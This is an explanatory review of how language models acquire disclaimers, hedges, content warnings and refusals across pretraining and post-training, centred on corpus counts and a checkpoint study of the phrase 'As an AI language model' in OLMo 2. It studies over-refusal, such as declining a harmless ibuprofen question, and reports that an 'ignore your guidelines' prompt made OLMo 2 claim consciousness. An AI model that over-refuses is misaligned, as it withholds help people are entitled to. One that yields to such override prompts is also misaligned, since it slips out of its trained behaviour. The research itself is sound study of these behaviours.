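# Where language models learn to caveat, warn and hedge

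## The behaviours, the stages of training and the meanings of "origin"

When asked about health, law or money, chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually say what they are not qualified to do, warn of dangers or use words like "probably", and sometimes they decline to answer. These models learn from text in several rounds, starting with trillions of words, mostly written by people, and ending with a much smaller amount of material that turns them into assistants. The caution could come from the early text, because people write disclaimers, or from the later material, because developers also train models to add them. A developer who wants to remove the useless caveats and keep the useful ones needs to know which part of training to change.

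Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen and paracetamol together for a headache. A typical answer might be: "I'm not a doctor, and this is general information only. Please read the next part carefully, because the wrong dose of either drug can be dangerous. Most healthy adults can probably take the two together for a few days, at the doses on the packets. People with stomach ulcers or kidney problems should avoid ibuprofen."

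The answer opens with a disclaimer, a statement that limits how far anyone should rely on the answer or its author. The sentence about wrong doses is a content warning, a notice that the material after it may be dangerous or, in other cases, distressing or offensive. "Probably" is a hedge, wording that weakens commitment to a claim. "Caveat" is the general word for all of these. The remark about ulcers and kidneys is medical information that some readers need, so counting it with the disclaimer would be misleading, even though it sounds just as cautious.

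A refusal would instead have read something like "I'm sorry, but I can't advise on medication. Please speak to a pharmacist." Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, count an answer as a refusal if it declines all or part of the request, so a reply that described both drugs but declined to say whether to combine them would also count. They divide refusals into those where the model cannot comply, because it lacks the information or skill, and those where it should not, because a law or policy forbids it. The headache refusal is worded as a "cannot" but is really a "should not", because the model has the information and withholds it. Since the question is harmless, this is also an over-refusal.

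### From base model to assistant

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the Olmo family of models (spelled OLMo in earlier releases) along with their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of each training stage for a version with seven billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Stage | Material | Size for Olmo 3 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
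| Pretraining | Web pages, code, scientific papers | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected text, including maths, code and instructions | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Requests paired with answers | 3.4 billion tokens |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse answers | About 260,000 pairs |
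| Reinforcement learning | Prompts whose answers earn a score | 171,950 prompts |

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the token that came next in the text more probable. The resulting base model continues text without fixed user and assistant roles. Given the headache question, it might continue with a second forum post asking the same thing.

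Mid-training keeps the same objective but changes the text. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction examples and written-out reasoning in Olmo 3's mid-training data to prepare the model for later training. A recent base model may therefore have been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text before anyone trains it to be an assistant, which complicates any test that assumes base models haven't been exposed to such text. The long-context extension that follows teaches the model to handle longer documents and has no obvious bearing on caveats.

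Everything after the base model is post-training. In SFT the model trains on example requests and the answers an assistant should give, wrapped in a chat template, the hidden formatting that marks which turns belong to the user and which to the assistant. The arithmetic is that of pretraining, except that in the standard version only the answer counts. For a request x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

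loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

If an example answer begins "I'm not a doctor", the model becomes more likely to begin that way after similar requests. Developers also deliberately include refusals in these examples. For Olmo 3, they prompted a language model to write conversations in which a user asks for something just beyond what a software tool can do and the assistant politely declines.

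Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, argues that every sentence in such a collection reflects a decision, whereas nobody can say why a given sentence is in a web crawl. The first claim is a little too strong. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2,152,112 SFT examples, and a developer who adopts two million examples has not considered each disclaimer in them. But somebody chose the sources and could have chosen others.

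Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better answer, a separate reward model learns to predict their picks, and the chat model is trained to score well on the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method used for Olmo 3, skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The pairs can also have unintended effects. For example, Ettinger and colleagues adjusted theirs to encourage concise answers, which could also reduce disclaimers.

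The last stage is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result (whether the sum is right, whether the code runs), and training reinforces the attempts that pass. If the program checks only the final number, caveats don't affect the reward. But Olmo 3's developers extended the stage to general chat, where another language model can score an answer from 1 to 10, and a disclaimer can raise or lower that score.

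Preference pairs and prompts are hard to convert into tokens, but for the smaller OLMo 2 1B, Šekrst estimates about 0.65 billion tokens of SFT text and 0.53 billion of preference text, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining. In Olmo 3 7B, the SFT stage has about one token for every 1,700 in pretraining. These ratios are a poor measure of how much each stage influences the model, because the small stages come last and consist almost entirely of an assistant answering.

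### Three things "where it was learned" can mean

The "origin" of the words "I'm not a doctor" in the headache answer can mean three things. The first is the source of the wording. People write that sentence in forum posts and advice columns, so a model can pick it up in pretraining. The second is what makes the model open with it by default, when the same pretraining text holds many health answers without it. Example answers in SFT could do that, or raters who preferred the careful version. The third is what triggers the sentence in a particular answer, which could be the word "ibuprofen", the fact that a person is asking about their own body, or just the presence of the chat template.

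The wording of this disclaimer probably comes from pretraining, the default from post-training, and the trigger from some mixture of the two. Other caveats may have different origins. Even the wording of a stock phrase about being an AI could come from fine-tuning. The word "probably" is so common in ordinary prose that only how often and where a model uses it needs explaining.

Šekrst makes much the same distinction, between a formula that was merely available in a model's training text and one that some stage of training made the assistant's default. The default also depended on the prompt's format. When Šekrst asked the fine-tuned OLMo 2 about consciousness in raw text, without the chat template, most of its trained way of describing itself disappeared, even though the weights were the same.

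*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) offers more formal support for distinguishing the behaviours available to a model from its default behaviours. It defines the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a target score. Pretrained models could already perform strongly, but often only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes, whereas after post-training less than a kilobyte was enough. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the result applies to disclaimers only by analogy, but it suggests how a base model could be capable of a behaviour and almost never show it.

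Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the meanings of "origin" are distinguished. Von Recum and colleagues write that models learn refusals during post-training. As a claim about where a model's default behaviour comes from, that can be true even if every word of its refusals appeared in its pretraining data.

The three are not fully independent, though. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares small models pretrained with medical tokens filtered out to models pretrained on unfiltered data. After both were trained to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, the filtered models refused health questions substantially more often. The models learned to refuse in post-training, but their pretraining data affected how well they learned it.

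### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers can count how often a phrase occurs in the text used at each training stage. They can compare checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, to see when a behaviour appears. They can estimate how much individual training examples contributed to a behaviour (data attribution). They can also alter the data, retrain the model and see what changes (an ablation).

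Counting can show that a wording was in the training data, but not that it had any effect. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that matches a model's output against 4.6 trillion tokens of its training text in about four and a half seconds, and they warn against reading the matching documents as causes. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes an OLMo model that did poorly at mathematics despite having plenty of it in its fine-tuning data. In samples of that data, 5 to 8 per cent of examples involved mathematics, yet the model solved only 8.5 per cent of a standard set of school maths problems, while Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 80.6 per cent.

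Counts also miss paraphrases, so a search for "I'm not a doctor" does not find "I have no medical training". Sometimes the counts come from a corpus similar to the one the model was trained on, not from that corpus itself. For OLMo 2, Šekrst and *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026), which traces models' stated confidence to their data, both searched an index of the Dolma v1.7 corpus. Šekrst acknowledges that this only approximates the text the model saw.

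Comparing checkpoints can show which stage of training caused a change. If a base model answers the headache question without a disclaimer and the copy saved after SFT adds one, SFT caused the change. The comparison cannot identify which of two million examples was responsible. It can also mislead when the tester gives the chat model its template and the base model plain text, because both the training and the prompt format differ.

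Data attribution is meant to identify the training examples behind a behaviour. A common method, the influence function, estimates how much the behaviour would shift if training gave one example slightly more weight. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked at an internal feature associated with requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, and searched for the training pair that had done most to link it to refusal. The top pair was a request for reasons why someone cannot speak English, answered with a refusal, which suggests how a model might learn to over-refuse.

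But a high influence score only estimates the effect of a very small change in an example's weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, selected 2.5 per cent of the SFT data by influence score in four open models and retrained each from its base. Deleting those examples, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects on how often the models declined unanswerable questions. Rewriting the answers while keeping the requests the same moved the behaviour in the intended direction. The contrast held for safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B, tested on XSTest, which measures over-refusal and gives higher scores to models that do it less. Rewriting the answers as refusals in the examples ranked most favourable to refusal lowered the score from 0.516 to 0.252, while doing the same to randomly chosen examples left it at 0.504. The influence scores therefore identified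 examples where rewriting the answer changes the model's behaviour, which is different from identifying examples the behaviour depends on.

Deleting training data does sometimes work. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that removing small, high-scoring subsets predictably reduced misaligned behaviour, and that gradient-based scoring did best where the training material differed sharply from the test material. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found little effect on most of the everyday OLMo habits they targeted, such as presenting both sides of an issue. A plausible explanation is that a trait planted in a few odd examples has no other source, whereas an ordinary habit of style is spread thinly through the whole collection.

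Retraining is the only one of these methods that tests a cause directly, and it needs tight control. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, holds the architecture, optimiser and evaluation fixed and matches the random seeds. It treats the result as the effect of one removal under one training procedure, which is a narrower claim than a general fact about the data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) applies similar control to OLMo 2. It runs the official post-training recipe, with identical data, order and seeds, on two versions of the model that differ in their earlier exposure to certain documents. About nine tenths of the raw statistical trace of those documents survived. This result concerns memory of documents, not caveats, but it is evidence against assuming that fine-tuning erases what a model learned earlier.

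A null result from retraining is harder to interpret. If researchers delete every disclaimer from the SFT data and the model still says "I'm not a doctor", the deleted examples may still have caused the habit in the original model, even though the remaining data or pretraining is enough to produce it without them.

The cost of pretraining also skews the evidence. Training the base model of Olmo 3 32B took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors, while post-training took about nine days. Most researchers can afford only to repeat the fine-tuning or to pretrain very small models, so there are far more controlled experiments on SFT than on pretraining. The fact that few experiments show pretraining matters is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't.

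All four methods need material that most developers keep private. Open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen come with their final weights but not their full training data. *OLMo* (2024) came with the full pretraining corpus, more than 500 checkpoints and tools for seeing which data the model had processed at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) added thousands of checkpoints and separate SFT and preference datasets. Pythia, an older family of base models with public checkpoints, is also useful because its corpus, the Pile, dates from before chatbot transcripts were common on the web, so it comes close to showing what a model learns from human writing alone.

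The open models are limited in scale. Šekrst's have between 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, and the largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion. Commercial assistants also go through far more post-training than either. Šekrst treats each model family as a separate case whose corpora must be counted separately. Evidence from OLMo and Pythia can show how a disclaimer gets into a model, but we can only infer that ChatGPT or Claude acquired theirs the same way.

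## Caveats and content warnings in human writing

Pretraining exposes a language model to many kinds of caveats before it is trained to be an assistant. How often they occur depends heavily on the writer and the audience. Hyland (2015), in *Corpora and written academic English*, compared 240 research articles with 56 university textbooks and found 15.1 hedges per 1,000 words in the articles and 8.1 in the textbooks. Hyland attributes the difference to purpose, since researchers presenting new claims to colleagues have to be careful and leave room for objections, while textbooks present settled knowledge to students. A model has to learn when academics hedge, as well as how, to predict both kinds of text well.

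### Disclaimers and advice

It is hard to say how common phrases like "not legal advice" and "consult your doctor" are on the web, because surveys of web corpora tend to list the most frequent strings, which are mostly formatting debris and standard notices. In *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), the most common phrases in the largest sets of translated pages came from hotel text and legal notices. *The Pile* (2021) counted every 13-word sequence in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The thousand most common each occurred at least 20,000 times, and they include Amazon's affiliate text, which sites use to disclose that they earn commission. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that one notice, telling visitors to register before logging in, was the text of 1.8 million documents in a corpus called OSCAR. These counts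 show that websites repeat standard notices very often, but a 13-word medical disclaimer could occur 19,000 times in Common Crawl without making the list.

*"It is important to consult" a linguist* (Casal, Stewart and Windsor, 2025) gives better figures for how people caveat advice. It compares human experts' answers to 1,237 medical and 3,932 financial questions with four sets of answers from ChatGPT (two from GPT-3.5, one each from GPT-4 and GPT-4o). In the medical answers, the experts told people to consult someone 35 times and ChatGPT did so 714 times. Per word, ChatGPT did so only about one and a half times as often, because its total appears to pool all four sets and its answers were two to five times as long.

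The wording differed much more. ChatGPT wrote "consult a healthcare professional", or the same phrase with another job title, 368 times, and the experts never did. At ChatGPT's rate per word, the experts would have written it about 27 times. They preferred advice such as "So consult cardiologist as soon as possible for this", which names the specialist and responds to the patient's problem.

In the financial answers, about a third of ChatGPT's 3,500 uses of "make" were in the phrases "before making any", "making a decision" and "make informed", compared with 3 of the experts' 301 uses. Casal and colleagues read these phrases as hedges, because they put conditions on the reader's decision and distance the writer from it. The experts' habits are unsurprising, since a medical professional answering a patient, for example, has no reason to write "I'm not a doctor" and can often say which colleague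 to see.

### Content warnings

Content warnings are a newer convention. According to *Trigger Warnings* (Wolska, Schröder and colleagues, 2022), they began appearing in online communities such as Tumblr and LiveJournal in the early 2000s, and universities started publishing guidelines on them around 2014. News outlets also put them before graphic reports. The richest data come from Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site that encourages authors to use four standard warnings and lets them add any tags they like. Wolska and colleagues collected 7,866,512 works from the site, of which 571,525 (7.3 per cent) carried the standard warning for graphic violence. The true share of violent stories is unknown, because authors can decline to use the warnings.

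In *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem*, Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2023) extended this to free-form tags, which they sorted into 36 categories. Their corpus has 58 billion words. They say that about half of the works have warnings from their authors, although their detailed tally comes to about 39 per cent. Either figure is high, and the researchers describe the site as one of the few communities where people routinely add warnings.

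These warnings differ from a chatbot's in both form and subject. Most simply name the content, and only about 62,000 of the 53 million tags contained an explicit marker such as "warning" or "tw:" (for "trigger warning"). They concern what happens in a story, whereas a chatbot might warn about the wrong dose of ibuprofen. For a related collection, *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports 174,391 works with a pornography warning, 42,084 with one for violence and 13,113 with one for suicide.

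The labels also come before the story, so a model predicting the next token learns mainly what kind of story follows a given warning. It can learn when to warn only from the title and whatever else precedes the labels. A chatbot, by contrast, has the user's whole request when it decides whether to warn. Even the full text of a story isn't enough to predict the author's decision reliably. Wiegmann and colleagues trained classifiers to assign warnings, and these scored only about 0.5 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

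A later paper, *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues, 2024), looked for the passages that call for a warning, since authors nearly always attach one to the whole document. Annotators labelled 4,135 passages and often had to rely on subjective judgement. The paper's own warning is much closer to a chatbot's: "This paper shows example text relating to Death."

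### What filtering removes

Developers clean web text before training on it, and their rules affect caveats, mostly by accident. One well-documented corpus is C4, short for the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They started from one month of Common Crawl and, among other steps:

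- kept only lines of at least three words that ended in a full stop or similar punctuation;
- dropped every page containing any word from a public list of obscene terms;
- dropped every line mentioning JavaScript, because so many pages warned visitors to switch it on;
- kept a single copy of any three-sentence passage that occurred more than once.

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) adds that C4 excludes text containing "terms of use", "privacy policy" or phrases about cookies.

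On a fan-fiction site, the first rule would delete a label like "Graphic Depictions of Violence" because it has no full stop, and the second would probably delete many of the sexually explicit stories. Only one copy of a three-sentence legal notice that appears on ten thousand sites would remain. But "I'm not a lawyer" in the middle of a forum post would usually remain wherever it appears, because the sentences around it differ from post to post.

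The filtering rules for RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, have a similar bias. According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), the developers discarded lines written mostly in capitals, one-word lines and counters such as "3 likes". If these lines held more than 5 per cent of a page's words, they discarded the whole page. Warranty disclaimers and many product safety notices are traditionally written in capitals, so the rule on capitals affects them disproportionately. The more recent pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) also removes lines that are more than half capitals, as well as lines with standard wording about cookies or European data protection.

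Filters of this kind remove short, shouted or heavily repeated notices and mostly leave the caveats that writers work into their paragraphs. That makes it a little harder to explain a chatbot's stock phrases as copies of the web's. The effect varies between corpora, though. C4 contains no exact duplicate documents, whereas *What's In My Big Data?* found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, another public corpus, were duplicates.

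The same goes for offensive material, which a classifier found in 1 to 16.5 per cent of documents, depending on the corpus. Removing such pages also removes any warnings on them. Whether this affects how a model warns is an open question. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) provides a version of C4 made without the obscene-word list, so someone could train one model on that version and another on standard C4, then compare their warnings.

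### Human, base and tuned prose

If chat models got their hedging only from human text, base models should hedge about as much as people do, and fine-tuning should change little. For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) collected 12,000 human texts, from academic articles and news to fiction, blogs, podcasts and scripts. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each text, had them write the next 500, and compared the results with what the human author had written next. Four of the 66 features they measured relate to hedging. The percentages below are relative to the human rate, with the smaller model first.

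| Feature | Human rate per 1,000 words | Llama 3 base, 8B and 70B | Llama 3 Instruct, 8B and 70B | GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges ("almost", "something like") | 1.3 | 89%, 92% | 62%, 67% | 50%, 63% |
| Possibility modals ("can", "may", "might", "could") | 5.7 | 99%, 99% | 111%, 116% | 144%, 104% |
| "Seem" and "appear" | 0.7 | 99%, 105% | 140%, 128% | 131%, 179% |
| Downtoners ("barely", "nearly", "slightly") | 1.9 | 68%, 73% | 60%, 57% | 155%, 118% |

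"Hedges" here is a narrow class, so the human rate is far below Hyland's. On the first three rows, the base models are close to people and the tuned models are not, which suggests that post-training changes how a model hedges. The tuned models use fewer vague approximations than people do but more of "may" and "seem", though the second row is inflated because it counts "can", which often expresses ability. Downtoners are an exception, since even the base models use too few of them. One company's tuned models use more downtoners than people do, and the other's use fewer.

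The base Llama models received only the text as a prompt, while the tuned ones were also told to keep its style, tone and diction. That instruction should have made the tuned models' output closer to human writing, so it is unlikely to explain why their output was further from it. A simple classifier using all the features could tell the tuned models' output from human writing more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for the base models.

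Other comparisons have produced broadly similar results. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) also had models continue human texts, and scaled the differences in style by how much one stretch of a human text normally differs from the next. They summarize in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) that base models generally matched people better than tuned models did, and that the differences from human style depended on the genre as well as the model.

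That dependence may explain why studies of single features disagree. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that models used more negations and adverbial clauses than scientists did, which suggests that the models qualified their sentences more, although the full set of features only weakly distinguished their writing from the scientists'. In the mixed genres that Reinhart and colleagues studied, the tuned models used "not" and similar negations at 61 to 80 per cent of the human rate.

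Chat models can also sound more certain than the people they imitate. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* compared real answers from the BBC programme *Question Time* with a model's imitations of the same speakers. Phrases like "I think" were much more common in the real answers (an effect size of 0.87, where 1 is the maximum). "I think" can announce an opinion as well as soften one, so the model left out some expressions of conviction along with the hedges. But *Writing to learn or learning to write?* (Reinhart, 2025) describes a similar result from Reinhart's colleagues, who had ChatGPT write introductions to statistical reports. These showed "less modulation of confidence" than introductions by students and published scientists.

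### From the corpus to the chatbot

The web is full of caveats, but they vary with the genre and the writer's position. A model that had only learned to caveat from web text should vary them the same way. The Llama 3 base models come fairly close when they continue a human text. ChatGPT, by contrast, gave patients with quite different complaints the same stock phrase, which none of the experts used. Chat models also drop some common hedges when they imitate other people's prose, but add conditions when they give their own advice. A general habit picked up from the web would not easily produce that difference, whereas training on examples of how an assistant should answer could.

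The caution may still come from pretraining, though. The web also has authors who tell everyone to see a healthcare professional, such as hospitals, insurers and the writers of drug leaflets, and post-training may teach a model only that it is now that sort of author. Casal and colleagues' comparison can't rule this out, because their human medical answers total only about 114,000 words and none of them is a leaflet. We would need to prompt a base model to write as an institution's assistant to see how much of the caution was already there.

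There is even less evidence about where chatbots' content warnings come from. No published study appears to have traced them to particular pretraining or fine-tuning data. Fan fiction labels differ from a chatbot's warnings in form, position and subject, although fan fiction is the obvious candidate because researchers have counted its warnings so carefully. "Please read the next part carefully", in the answer about ibuprofen, is closer to the leaflet in the packet than to a fan fiction label.

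## The phrase "As an AI language model" from corpus to chatbot

Hospitals, leaflet writers and forum users all write health disclaimers, so it is hard to tell which source a chatbot learned them from. "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings" is easier to trace, because people have little reason to write it unless they are quoting or imitating a chatbot. Šekrst followed the phrase from pretraining text to finished assistant in two families of small open models.

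The main tests used 34 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and 32 of the OLMo 2 1B base model, whose names give their approximate number of weights. Šekrst then tested three later versions of OLMo 2 1B, which its developers saved after SFT, after preference optimisation and after a final round of reinforcement learning. The tests drew on a fixed set of forty items. Twelve measure which word a model predicts next. Ten each turn a claim such as "I have feelings" into five kinds of prompt, from a plain question to a story about a chatbot. Each checkpoint produced 25 answers to each of these prompts, or 1,250 in total. Another ten items compare the probabilities of similar sentences, and the last eight are chat questions, which only the fine-tuned versions received.

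### How often the phrase occurs

Šekrst counted phrases in the Pile (Pythia's pretraining corpus), Dolma v1.7 (a stand-in for OLMo 2's), and the SFT and preference mixtures used to fine-tune OLMo 2. The figures are occurrences per billion tokens.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma v1.7 | SFT mixture | Preference mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have personal opinions" | 0 | 0.04 | 224 | 142 |
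| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

"As an AI language model" is more than nine thousand times as frequent in the SFT mixture as in Dolma, and it never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. "I don't have time" is less than a third as frequent in the SFT mixture as in Dolma, so the fine-tuning examples don't simply contain more first-person sentences of every kind. "I don't have time" is three to four times as common as "I don't have access" in both pretraining corpora, but "I don't have access" is about seven to nine times as common as "I don't have time" in the two fine-tuning mixtures.

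The fine-tuning rates are approximate because Šekrst estimated the size of those mixtures by assuming four characters per token. Under other plausible assumptions, the SFT figure ranges from 2,398 to 2,931, a variation that is negligible compared with the gap.

The phrase's absolute counts are much closer, though, at 742 in Dolma and 1,737 in the SFT mixture. If OLMo 2's four trillion pretraining tokens contained it at Dolma's rate, the model was trained on it about 1,100 times before fine-tuning. That difference is too small to explain why SFT affected the model's behaviour so much more than pretraining did. A likelier reason is that the SFT examples concentrate the phrase in very little text, come at the end of training, and put the phrase in the assistant's own answers.

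The phrase probably got into the SFT mixture from earlier chatbots. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the developers combined synthetic examples with existing instruction datasets, including WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The developers found that examples mentioning a date cutoff were associated with invented cutoff dates and with answers that began "As an AI language model...", so they removed those examples from the mixture for the 1B and 32B models. The 1B model still uses the phrase, for example when someone asks whether it is conscious. If Šekrst counted the earlier mixture, the count of 2,664 is somewhat too high for the 1B model.

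The preference figure of 4,907 is harder to interpret because it combines preferred and rejected answers, and the phrase could appear mainly in the rejected ones. The developers had GPT-4o rate answers from 20 models for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well they followed instructions. It isn't obvious whether such ratings would favour answers containing the phrase.

### Completing the sentence

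One test item gives the model the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and records how probable it finds six possible next words: "feelings", "emotions", "opinions", "access", "hands" and "data". Šekrst rescales the six probabilities so that they add up to 1. For "feelings",

P(feelings) = p(feelings) / [p(feelings) + p(emotions) + p(opinions) + p(access) + p(hands) + p(data)],

where each p is the model's probability for that word after the prompt. A result of 0.25 means a quarter of the probability that these six words share. The chance of "feelings" among all possible words could be much lower.

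Before training, OLMo 2's preferences among the six words are arbitrary. After a billion tokens "access" is at 0.61, and by 147 billion it is at 0.95. After all four trillion tokens, "access" is at 0.96 and "feelings" at 0.0013. SFT then raises "feelings" to 0.246, nearly 200 times its earlier value, and lowers "access" to 0.24, while "opinions" is slightly ahead of both at 0.30. Preference optimisation changes much less, leaving "feelings" at 0.23 and "access" at 0.21. The model receives this item as raw text at every stage, so the chat template can't have caused the jump.

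Šekrst attributes the base model's choice to ordinary English, in which people say they don't have access to something far more often than they say they don't have feelings. Pythia is good evidence for this because its training data didn't contain the phrase, yet its last checkpoint gives "access" a probability of 0.94 and "feelings" 0.005.

But word frequency is only part of the explanation. "I don't have access" is about 34 times as common as "I don't have feelings" in Dolma, whereas OLMo 2 assigns "access" about 740 times the probability of "feelings". Presumably the mention of a language model also makes the base model more likely to continue with something about computers.

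After SFT, a model given the opening phrase is about as likely to continue with a statement about feelings as with one about access. This item doesn't measure how often a model would open that way on its own.

### The prediction that failed

Dolma contains chatbot transcripts and the Pile predates them, so Šekrst expected OLMo 2 to pick up the chatbot's way of finishing the sentence during pretraining. It didn't, and "feelings" never rose above about 0.02 from the first billion tokens to the last.

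Mid-training didn't help either, although FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers, makes up 11 to 17 per cent of OLMo 2's mid-training mixes. At the eight checkpoints from this stage, "feelings" was at most 0.0021. FLAN comes mostly from older academic datasets, so a model could learn to follow instructions from it without seeing a chatbot describe itself.

The OLMo 2 base model had still learned something about chatbots. About 29 per cent of its continuations mention an AI in the third person, as in "the chatbot replied". The speaker describes itself as an AI in only 765 of 40,000 continuations, and 74 per cent of those came from the story prompt, in which someone asks a chatbot a question and the model has to supply the reply. The speaker does this in about 7 per cent of the story continuations, compared with 0.8 per cent for plain questions.

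The chatbots in these stories often answer in the negative, with 134 of 250 story answers counted as denials at the end of the main pretraining stage. So the base model can play a chatbot that makes denials when a story calls for one, but it doesn't take on that role when someone simply asks it a question. Fine-tuning reversed this. Šekrst divides the number of answers in which the speaker is an AI by the number that mention an AI in the third person. This ratio rose from 0.06 at the end of the main pretraining stage to 1.95 in the released assistant.

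Pythia-410M produced only 62 such self-descriptions in 42,500 continuations, and Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. Newer training text is one possible reason OLMo 2 1B differs, but that model is also more than twice the size and was trained on far more text. Phrases such as "the chatbot said" and "asked the chatbot" are only about one and a half times as frequent in Dolma as in the Pile, so the newer text is a weaker explanation than the raw totals (1,415 and 138) suggest.

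The failed prediction is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of OLMo 2's training data came from a corpus other than Dolma v1.7. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* lists 3.9 trillion pretraining tokens, of which 3.71 trillion come from another web corpus, DCLM-Baseline. According to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), DCLM-Baseline covers web crawls from 2013 to 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so its answers had almost no time to spread across the web before the corpus ended. The experiment shows that trillions of tokens of mostly pre-ChatGPT text did not train the phrase into OLMo 2, but it doesn't test the effect of a web full of chatbot text.

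*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. A newer base model may have learned from such text to refuse requests and to describe itself as an AI language model. But even if the phrase "As an AI language model" became a hundred times as frequent as it is in Dolma, it would occur about 28 times per billion tokens, roughly a hundredth of its rate in the SFT mixture.

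### What each fine-tuning stage adds

The open-ended answers show how the assistant's defaults changed after pretraining. The table gives percentages of answers, first with the chat template and then without it. The base model has no template, so it has only one figure.

| Answers | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Released assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts: speaker describes itself as an AI | 1.8 | 31.1 / 7.1 | 33.5 / 5.5 | 33.8 / 5.2 |
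| Plain question: denials | 41.2 | 44.0 / 44.0 | 61.2 / 42.0 | 58.8 / 36.0 |
| Plain question: assertions | 30.0 | 25.2 / 27.2 | 12.4 / 26.0 | 8.0 / 32.4 |
| Prompt says the model has no inner life: denials | 53.6 | 96.0 / 52.8 | 92.0 / 50.0 | 92.0 / 48.8 |

With the template, SFT accounts for nearly all of the rise in AI self-description, but it hardly changed how often the model denied things like having feelings when asked a plain question. Preference optimisation left self-description almost unchanged, while halving how often the model asserted such things and raising denials from 44 to 61 per cent. The last stage, reinforcement learning, made little further difference to these answers.

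The base model's 41 per cent denial rate is partly a product of the scoring. Šekrst classified answers by keyword, so any answer containing "no" or "I don't" could count as a denial, even one the model wrote in the voice of an imaginary person in an interview. Changes between stages are more reliable than the absolute levels.

Even the trained default is easy to override. Asked "Are you conscious?" in a chat, the released assistant denied it in 23 of 25 answers. When the question began with an instruction to ignore its guidelines, it said yes in 19 of 25. The version saved after SFT said yes to that same prompt in only 3 of 25. The later stages therefore made the model less likely to claim consciousness when asked plainly, but more likely to claim it when told to ignore its guidelines. With 25 answers each, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be chance.

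Only 12 of the released assistant's 1,250 answers counted as hedged, so OLMo 2 learned a disclaimer about being an AI without learning to sound unsure about it. That count may be too low, because Šekrst stored only the first 300 characters of each answer. About seven in ten answers from the last two versions reached that limit, and any of them could have gone on to say that nobody knows for certain. The limit matters less for "As an AI language model", which normally comes at the start.

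The counts explain finer changes less well. Šekrst compared sentences such as "I feel anxious today" with "You feel anxious today", using the average log probability per token. The first-person sentences scored slightly higher in the base model, by 0.15, but lower after SFT, by 0.36. First-person wording also becomes relatively rarer in the fine-tuning text, which could explain the shift. But across the seven sentence sets with enough data, the change in frequency and the change in the model had a correlation of −0.38, which would be positive if frequency explained the shift. Seven sets are too few to settle the matter.

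The case for "As an AI language model" is much stronger, because the gap in frequency is very large, the behaviour changes at the stage where the phrase becomes common, and OLMo 2's developers noticed a similar connection in their data. However, Šekrst tested only existing checkpoints and did not retrain the model without the phrase.

### Without the chat template

Šekrst also gave the fine-tuned versions the same raw text as the base model, to separate the effect of the template from that of training. The released assistant then described itself as an AI in 5.2 per cent of answers, down from 33.8. The base model's rate is 1.8 per cent, so removing the template eliminated about nine tenths of the increase over the base model. Assertions in reply to plain questions returned to roughly the base model's level, and so did denials in reply to prompts saying that the model has no inner life.

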